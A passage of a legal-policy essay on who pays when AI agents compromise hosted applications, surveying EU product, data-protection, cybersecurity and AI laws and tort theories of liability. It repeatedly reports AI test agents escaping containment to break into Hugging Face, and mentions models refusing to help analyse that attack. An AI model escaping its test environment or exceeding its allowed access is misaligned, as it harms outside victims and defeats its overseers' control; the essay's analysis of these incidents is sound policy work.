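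The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

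Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability also does not shrink because an attacker contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a security flaw. American courts would have to argue over this question. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award, for instance if they ignored an update that would have prevented the damage. When several companies are liable, the victim can collect the full award from any of them, and a cap in a hosting contract can't limit that claim.

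A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, judged by the most advanced knowledge available rather than by what the company knew. The defence covers a zero-day only if it was undiscoverable, which excludes any flaw that an AI agent would have found in a check costing $4. Member states may remove this defence for certain products.

The directive does not require anyone to supply security updates, but a manufacturer that controls its software is liable for damage that a necessary update would have prevented. The manufacturer can avoid liability if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. This defence rarely applies to hosted applications, because the manufacturer installs the updates itself.

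### Personal data: controllers and processors

The GDPR covers leaks of personal data, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It divides companies into controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. A customer that collects personal data through its application is normally the controller, and the hosting platform is its processor. The platform is also the controller of its customers' account details. Zeabur therefore had both roles in October 2026, when an attacker, possibly an AI agent, exposed account information and customers' stored variables.

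The platform and the customer must both take security measures that suit the risk, however their shared responsibility model divides the work. They also need a written contract that obliges the platform to help the customer meet its security duties. A bakery that leaves its customer list open to strangers has probably broken its duty, and so has a platform that lets an intruder move from one customer's workload to another's data.

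Under the GDPR, the platform must tell the customer about a personal data breach "without undue delay". The customer then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Suppose a platform discovers at 09:00 on Thursday that a bakery's customer list has been stolen, and tells the bakery at 09:00 on Friday. The bakery has until 09:00 on Monday, because weekends count towards the 72 hours. It can send an incomplete notice and add details later. If the list includes allergies or other sensitive details, the bakery probably also has to tell the people on it, because the GDPR requires this when the risk to them is high.

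A warning that misses some customers, as Zeabur's first notice did in August, therefore delays the notices that those customers must send. As in California, the theft of a company's API key may not require a notice unless the thief could use the key to access personal data.

The 72-hour deadline may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, but that no duty has changed yet. The member states still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament.

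Anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear that stolen data will be misused can be enough for a claim. It also held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove that its security was adequate. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be appropriate for simply losing control of one's data. At that rate, a leak affecting 3,000 of the bakery's customers would cost €300,000.

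If the bakery and the platform both broke their duties and contributed to the leak, the bakery's customers could claim the full €300,000 from either one. Whichever paid could then recover part of it from the other, and the cap in the hosting contract might greatly affect how much. A processor that followed its instructions and met its own duties under the GDPR owes nothing, so in that case the bakery would bear the whole loss.

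### NIS2 and the platform's own security

The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for companies in important sectors, including cloud and data-centre providers. It usually covers a provider with at least 50 staff, or with annual turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Many young platforms could be too small to be covered. A larger platform based outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state if it offers services in the EU.

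Covered providers must control access, handle vulnerabilities, keep backups and manage risks from suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. Fines for the largest providers can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If these rules applied to Zeabur, its unlimited keys and open internal network would have been hard to justify.

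A provider must send the national authority or incident-response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A 2024 Commission regulation defines "significant" for cloud providers. An incident qualifies if data related to the service is compromised by a suspected malicious act, or if the service's availability is limited for over 5% of its EU users for more than an hour.

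Under that definition, if NIS2 covers Railway, the company would clearly have had to report the theft it suffered in October, which it strongly suspects involved an AI agent. It might also have had to report the cryptocurrency mining that slowed up to 10% of its workloads in December 2025, depending on how many EU users the mining affected.

It is less clear whether a platform must report an attack like the one launched from Modal, where Modal's own service kept working and its other customers' data stayed safe. NIS2 requires providers to warn the recipients of their services where appropriate, but Hugging Face was not a recipient of Modal's services, so it may have had no more right to a direct warning than it had under California law.

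### The Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 regulates companies that run services, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act regulates those that make connected products, including software. Most of the Act's duties start on December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since September 11, 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report for those is due within a month.

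The reports go to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have to search old products for exploited flaws, but a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period.

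Purely hosted services are mostly outside the Act. The Act covers a remote service only if a product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer designed the service or had it designed. The bakery's assistant would therefore probably be outside the Act if people used it only through a browser. If the bakery also released it as a phone app, the Act would cover the app and the part of the assistant that runs on the platform. NIS2 would still govern the platform's own infrastructure.

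Railway's zero-day was in an internal build system that the company does not sell as a product, so the Act probably did not require Railway to report it. The altered downloads of OVHcloud's command-line tool look more like a reportable incident, because customers install that tool on their own computers.

Open-source software falls outside the Act if nobody supplies it commercially. The Act places lighter duties on "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use. TechTarget includes stewards among those with reporting duties since September, but the article that extends reporting to them appears to apply only from December 2027. Vercel gives Next.js away but earns money by hosting applications built with it, which arguably makes the supply commercial. If so, Vercel would now have to report a flaw like React2Shell within 24 hours of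 learning that attackers were exploiting it.

The volunteer who maintains a small component may have no duties or liability under either the Act or the Product Liability Directive. This seems fair to the volunteer, but a flaw in the component may then go unreported unless a commercial product contains it.

### What the AI Act asks of the most capable models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission counts loss of control and offensive hacking among these risks. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

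The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of a few benchmark files may not qualify. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. On July 20, OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the code covers models still in testing, a report would have been due by July 25.

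An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2 as planned. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and victims receive none of the money.

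The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer for refusing. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), who said that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. He also said that a withdrawal may achieve little if the model remains available on the internet. This point is stronger, because any model that people have already downloaded is likely to remain available.

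### The dispute over the research exemption

The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market, according to the text on activeMind.legal. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model, so the exemption seems at first to apply.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial that gathers data outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI never meant to run such a trial, even though an agent that breaks into a real company is operating in the real world. This exception seems to apply more clearly to a company that deliberately tests in public than to one that loses control of a private test.

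The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission said it would assess each incident separately, but Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty".

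A broad exemption would also be odd because the tests that the Act demands would be the part of development it did not regulate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in July that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). A developer could answer that the Act requires it to test the model by the release date and leaves the safety of the testing to other laws. That reading is possible, but it does not account for the risk that materialised in July.

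### The Commission's inquiries

On August 26 the Commission said it had sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews, cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

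Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, in which case the Commission would not have to show that the attack itself broke the Act.

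Timing could give OpenAI a further defence. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties had applied since August 2025, as Tech Policy Press notes, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would have an easier case over a failure that continued into August. It can also fine a company for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers, whether or not the research exemption applies.

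### After one compromised application

Suppose the bakery and everyone it deals with are in the EU, and its assistant and the components in it reached the market after December 9, 2026. An intruder uses an AI agent to exploit a flaw in one of those components. The agent copies the bakery's customer list, wipes the private files on a stranger's home computer and attacks a clinic.

| Who owes it | What they owe | To whom | Source of the duty |
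|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Notice within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| Bakery | A warning if the risk is high, and compensation if it broke its duties | People on the customer list | GDPR |
| Bakery | Compensation for the lost files, even without carelessness | Owner of the home computer | Product Liability Directive |
| Platform | Notice without undue delay | Bakery | GDPR |
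| Platform | Compensation if it broke its own duties | People on the customer list | GDPR |
| Platform, if NIS2 covers it and the incident is significant | An early warning within 24 hours | National authority or response team | NIS2 |
| Commercial maker of the component | An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack | National response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Commercial maker of the component | Compensation for the lost files, even without carelessness | Owner of the home computer | Product Liability Directive |
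| Volunteer maker of the component | Nothing under these five laws | Nobody | Exemptions for non-commercial open-source software |
| AI developer, if its model poses systemic risk | A report, if the attack counts as a serious incident | AI Office | AI Act |
| Criminal operator | Compensation for the harm | All the victims | National law |
| Bakery, platform, component maker or AI developer, if careless | Possibly compensation | Clinic | National law on fault |

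## Which party should bear the loss

If a criminal's AI agent breaks into a bakery's application and uses it to wipe a clinic's records, the criminal should pay, and few people would dispute that. But the clinic rarely collects any money. The main disagreement is over who should pay when the criminal has vanished or has no assets, or when the agent belonged to a company that never meant to attack anyone.

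Which party should bear the loss depends partly on what liability is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts an economic view with views based on responsibility. Economists note that society already accepts some accidents, for example by allowing cars, and want the law to produce the right amount of safety. On the responsibility-based views, the law settles what people owe to those they harm. Both approaches usually lead to the same result for someone who left an endpoint open to strangers, but they can lead to different results for a careful company whose agent escaped anyway.

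### The least-cost avoider and the Hand formula

According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that, apart from doing justice, accident law should keep total costs down. Those costs include the harm, precautions, insurance and settling claims. The least-cost avoider is the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Making that party pay gives it a reason to prevent the harm.

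American courts often use the Hand formula to judge carelessness. It applies similar reasoning to a single precaution, comparing the precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents, as Pandya explains in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*.

Suppose a company is testing agents that might escape, take over a customer's application and do $500,000 of damage to a clinic. If nobody takes precautions, the chance of this is 0.1% a year, so the expected annual loss is $500. More capable agents then raise the chance to 2% and the expected loss to $10,000. These figures are invented.

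| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of the risk it removes | Expected loss prevented at 0.1% | Expected loss prevented at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requires a login | $200 | 90% | $450 | $9,000 |
| Platform blocks outbound connections | $600 | 70% | $350 | $7,000 |
| Operator monitors its agents more closely | $4,000 | 80% | $400 | $8,000 |

At 0.1%, only the login is worth its cost. At 2%, all three precautions are, so a platform and an operator that were behaving reasonably become careless without changing anything they do. They also have to be able to foresee the danger. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that this "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

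The table shows the effect of each precaution on its own. If the customer already requires a login, the remaining expected loss at 2% is $1,000. Blocking outbound connections would prevent $700 of that for $600, so it is still narrowly worth doing. Closer monitoring would then prevent $240 of the remaining $300, but it costs $4,000. Unlike a login, which protects one application, monitoring protects every application the agents might reach, so it becomes worth its cost again once they threaten 17 applications like this one.

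If none of the three parties took precautions, all were at fault, and none can fairly use the others' failures as an excuse. Dividing the loss among them is harder. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Colorado now has courts divide fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases involving automated decisions. It also cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries less often put a victim's fault above 50% in places where doing so would leave the victim with nothing. Jurors may therefore choose percentages partly for their effect on what the victim recovers.

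In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) propose a test that spares courts the Hand calculation, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss it would prevent. The court decides only which party was best placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party is strictly liable, meaning it pays for the loss whether or not it was careless, and it can decide for itself which precautions are worth their cost.

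*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that technology changes too fast, and social costs are too hard to measure, for courts to identify which party could have prevented a loss at lower cost. He preferred a simpler form of strict liability. His objection is strong here, since a court may have to judge a precaution years after agents have made it obsolete. But simple strict liability doesn't determine which of five contributors to an attack should pay, so a court still has to compare what each could have done to prevent it.

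### Charging the customer

The customer chose the code, decided which parts of it strangers could reach, and benefits from the application. The customer also knows best what the application is supposed to do. If people should answer for the risks they choose to create, the customer should bear the loss. Modal's account of the July incident, in which the customer itself had opened the endpoint, supports this view.

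However, a customer such as a bakery can't keep up with agents that test every exposed service for a dollar or two each. A single mistake is enough for an attacker, so the bakery has to avoid all of them. Trent argues that even well-resourced teams struggle, because cloud services change faster than most of these teams can learn the safe settings.

Courts have long held people to a standard that some can't meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who had heard that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best and held him liable anyway. A court could readily expect a bakery to require a login, but not to find a zero-day in somebody else's component.

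The login is worth its cost even if it usually fails to stop the attack. In July, OpenAI's agents might well have found another machine if a login had blocked them. A login that removed only 10% of the risk in the example would still prevent $1,000 of expected loss for $200.

A worse problem for this view is that the bakery has only $10,000. It can't lose more than that, so a possible bill for $500,000 gives it little more reason to be careful than a bill for $10,000, and the clinic would still be $490,000 short. Charging customers for losses is a sensible way to get them to take simple precautions, but a poor way to compensate anyone for a large loss.

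### Charging the platform for spillover

Only the platform can fix weak isolation, an open internal network or a dangerous default. Neighbouring customers can't inspect them, and outsiders never agreed to them. The platform can also spread a loss across all its customers. Lin accepted much of this after the August attack on Zeabur.

Trent sympathizes with both sides but sets out the main objection to unlimited platform liability for customers' mistakes, which is that it would probably raise prices and slow the release of new features. If a platform with 100,000 customers spread $2 million a year in spillover losses equally among them, each would pay an extra $20 a year. That is about 3% of what a customer with a $50 monthly bill pays in a year, but it is more than a free account brings in, so platforms might stop offering free accounts to students and hobbyists.

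The platform would also have a reason to read customers' code and reject anything unusual. A researcher's internet scanner, a privacy relay and a program that checks thousands of websites can all look like attacks. Railway's mistaken shutdown of February 11 illustrates what can happen when a platform acts on suspicion, and a platform facing a large bill for every missed attack would do so more often.

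These objections are strong against making the platform pay for every loss that starts on its machines, but much weaker against making it pay only when an attacker gets through barriers it built or takes keys it stored. A platform reduces that narrower liability by improving its barriers, which doesn't require reading anyone's code.

Losses from attacks on outsiders are harder to assign, because the attacker might not cross any barrier. A reasonable rule would make the platform share the loss if it left outbound access open by default on a workload that accepts strangers' code, or if it ignored a report of an attack. A customer who needs unusual connections could turn off the default block on outbound access and take over the responsibility. Customers could then still run unusual software, although they might need insurance.

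### Charging the operator

OpenAI operated the agents in July. According to eNCA, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its human employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent very differently, "at least for now". Willison (2026) quotes Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing people with software.

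*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The post reasons that if one party is fully responsible, it will work to reduce harm, but if it can escape liability by following procedures, it will focus on those instead.

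It seems odd to find that a company intended something nobody in it knew about. That oddity is a good reason to reject such a finding for criminal punishment, but it matters less for compensation, since employers already pay for many wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, including wrongs the employer tried to prevent.

In practice, this rule helps only if the victim can find the operator and the operator has money. It covers the July attack well but does very little about thieves who run a downloaded model on stolen computing power.

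### Charging the AI developer

A victim who cannot recover the loss from the operator may seek compensation from the AI developer. The developer created or released the ability that the attacker used, knows more about it than anyone else, and can often afford to pay. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

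Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this liability should be strict, because negligence law looks too narrowly at conduct. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or the car needed to be so large. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released the model. He would class frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping tigers, for which people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

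Schäfer and Schönenberger use an example to show how negligence and strict liability differ. An activity is worth 100 to the person doing it, proper care costs 80, and the harm that remains despite the care is 30. Under negligence, a person who takes proper care doesn't pay for that harm, so they go ahead and gain 20, while society as a whole loses 10. Under strict liability, they would have to pay for the harm and would lose 10 themselves, so they wouldn't go ahead.

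The nineteenth-century English case *Rylands v Fletcher* is a precedent for liability when something dangerous escapes. Water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay even though he had not known that his land connected with the mine (UK Human Rights Blog, *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs*, 2026). Two reservoir disasters in the preceding years had killed more than 300 people, which probably influenced the judges.

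In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) suggests that a company hosting a model and the model's user might each be liable for the full harm from testing or using it. He appears to mean the host of the attacking model, not a platform like Modal that hosted only the hijacked application. He concedes that courts have reserved this kind of liability for activities that threaten physical harm, while most of the losses in these attacks are financial.

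### The case against strict liability for developers

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the fullest criticism of a general rule of strict liability for misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The rule would make the developer pay for the theft, which seems absurd.

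He also objects that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit, and so would hold back useful abilities, including those that defenders need. Commercial models had already refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack, and strict liability for misuse would encourage more refusals and fewer open releases.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should subsidize the benefits directly and use liability to deal with the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's choice about a particular request. If writing code for a stranger could cost the developer millions and earns it almost nothing, the developer will refuse, however large its annual grant. Ramakrishnan's argument seems right for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can make the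 same request.

A narrower form of strict liability would cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as attacking critical infrastructure without human help. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify, since finding a flaw in complicated code may be the first step of an attack or of a repair. He thinks courts would weigh risks against benefits, which negligence law does more openly.

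The two also disagree about disasters too large for any company to pay for. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion but earns more. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule does give it a reason, because a careful developer might not have to pay.

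Weil proposes extra damages for near misses to address harms too large to insure. If a model did modest harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, its developer would also pay for that larger risk. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, these damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, they probably can't deter the worst harms. He would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

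The insolvency argument has little force against liability for the attacks on hosting platforms so far, because a large AI developer could easily pay the known costs. Near-miss damages are more relevant. OpenAI's agents took mostly benchmark files, but their access would have let them do far more harm. Ordinary damages would reflect only the harm that occurred, and only if somebody sued. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that his company would not sue for the time being.

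Ramakrishnan proposes changing negligence law so that when a model does something closely resembling a crime, a jury should be able to find the developer negligent on that evidence alone. He would also extend the duty of care to some purely financial losses from such behaviour. Hugging Face would benefit from both changes, since it would not have to prove exactly what OpenAI did wrong or show damage to its property.

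After an escape like the one in July, these reforms and strict liability would usually give the same result. They differ when the company can prove that it took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability seems better then, at least for hacking tests, because the company chose to run the test and keeps most of the benefit, while the stranger had no say. Some safety tests also benefit the public, and strict liability would make them more expensive. But a company can reduce the expense by containing its agents, and it can insure against the rest.

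When strangers misuse a released model, Ramakrishnan has the better argument, and developers should pay only if they were careless. A criminal's involvement doesn't necessarily clear the developer. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a malicious prompt can be the main legal cause of the harm while the developer still bears some liability for making a tool that was so easy to exploit.

Open-weight models are a problem for every version of this rule. Weil thinks the developer of such a model could plausibly be liable if somebody used the model, even somewhat modified, to do harm. He admits that judgments are hard to enforce against foreign developers with few assets in the victim's country. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so in practice the rule might apply mainly to developers whose models already have the most safeguards.

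Any strong liability rule can also discourage disclosure. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating risks if the findings could appear in a lawsuit. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the public knew about the July attack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Liability for escapes therefore needs to come with a duty to report them, and the penalty for concealing an escape needs to exceed what a company saves by hiding it.

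### Charging the maintainer

The maintainer of a component is sometimes the least-cost avoider by a wide margin. If 10,000 customers each spend $4 to look for the same flaw, they spend $40,000 in total, while the maintainer could find it once for $4 and fix it for everyone.

However, unpaid volunteers write much of this software. A volunteer who faces a $500,000 claim over a component will probably stop publishing, and the 10,000 customers will have to write their own versions, with new flaws. Being able to prevent harm cheaply is therefore not enough reason to make a party pay for the harm. The party also needs some way to recover the cost.

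A company that maintains a component to attract paying customers has revenue it could use to cover losses. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, notes that courts stopped enforcing manufacturers' disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still generally enforce them for software. Ending that protection for commercial maintainers that are slow to fix known flaws would not affect volunteers. Platforms and businesses that depend on volunteers' components could pay for the $4 check and for someone's time to act on the results, and they would have more reason to do so if they were liable for the damage.

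### Three kinds of attacker

The rules give very different results depending on who was behind the attack.

| Who pays | An agent that its operator never meant to attack anyone | A criminal's agent | An attacker nobody identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The operator escapes the bill, and a small customer can't cover it | The victim gets whatever the customer has | The same |
| Platform, for spillover | The victim gets its money, but the platform needs a right to recover from the operator | Works where the platform's barriers or defaults failed | Works equally well |
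| Operator | Works best | The criminal can seldom pay | Fails |
| AI developer | Often the same company as the operator | Works only if the victim can identify the model and reach its developer | Fails |
| Commercial maintainer | Works if its component let the agent in | The same | The same |

The July attack is classed under unintended agents only because OpenAI came forward. Until then, Hugging Face would have had nobody to sue under a rule that held only operators liable.

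Rules about AI developers and operators aren't enough on their own, because the customer and the platform are usually the only parties a victim can still find. This remains true of most of the autumn thefts.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence is truly unavailable, but adds that a gap in the evidence "is not neutral" if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. The same reasoning applies to platforms such as Railway and Zeabur, whose logs left it unclear exactly what the attackers took. If a customer's key was among those exposed and somebody misused it soon afterwards, the platform should have to show that the key leaked elsewhere.

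A combination of rules covers more cases than any single rule. Operators would be liable for what their own agents do, even if they were not careless. Platforms would be liable for failures of their barriers and for the keys they store. Customers would be liable for failing to take simple precautions such as requiring logins, and AI developers and commercial maintainers would be liable for carelessness. If several parties are liable, the victim should be able to recover the full loss from any of them except a small customer, and the liable parties should then divide the cost among themselves. This puts some pressure on wealthy platforms to settle claims that are mostly someone else's fault, which is one reason to limit platforms' liability to what they control.

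In some cases, the victim would still have no one to recover its losses from. For example, an unknown attacker might use a zero-day in a volunteer's component to reach a clinic through a customer and a platform that had both taken every reasonable precaution. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends mandatory insurance alongside strict liability for some AI harms, but an AI developer's policy won't help if nobody knows which model the attacker used. The clinic would need its own policy, or a fund that hosting platforms and AI developers pay into. Charging $1 a year for each of Railway's more than five million workspaces would raise over $5 million, about seven times the value of the AI usage stolen after its October breach.
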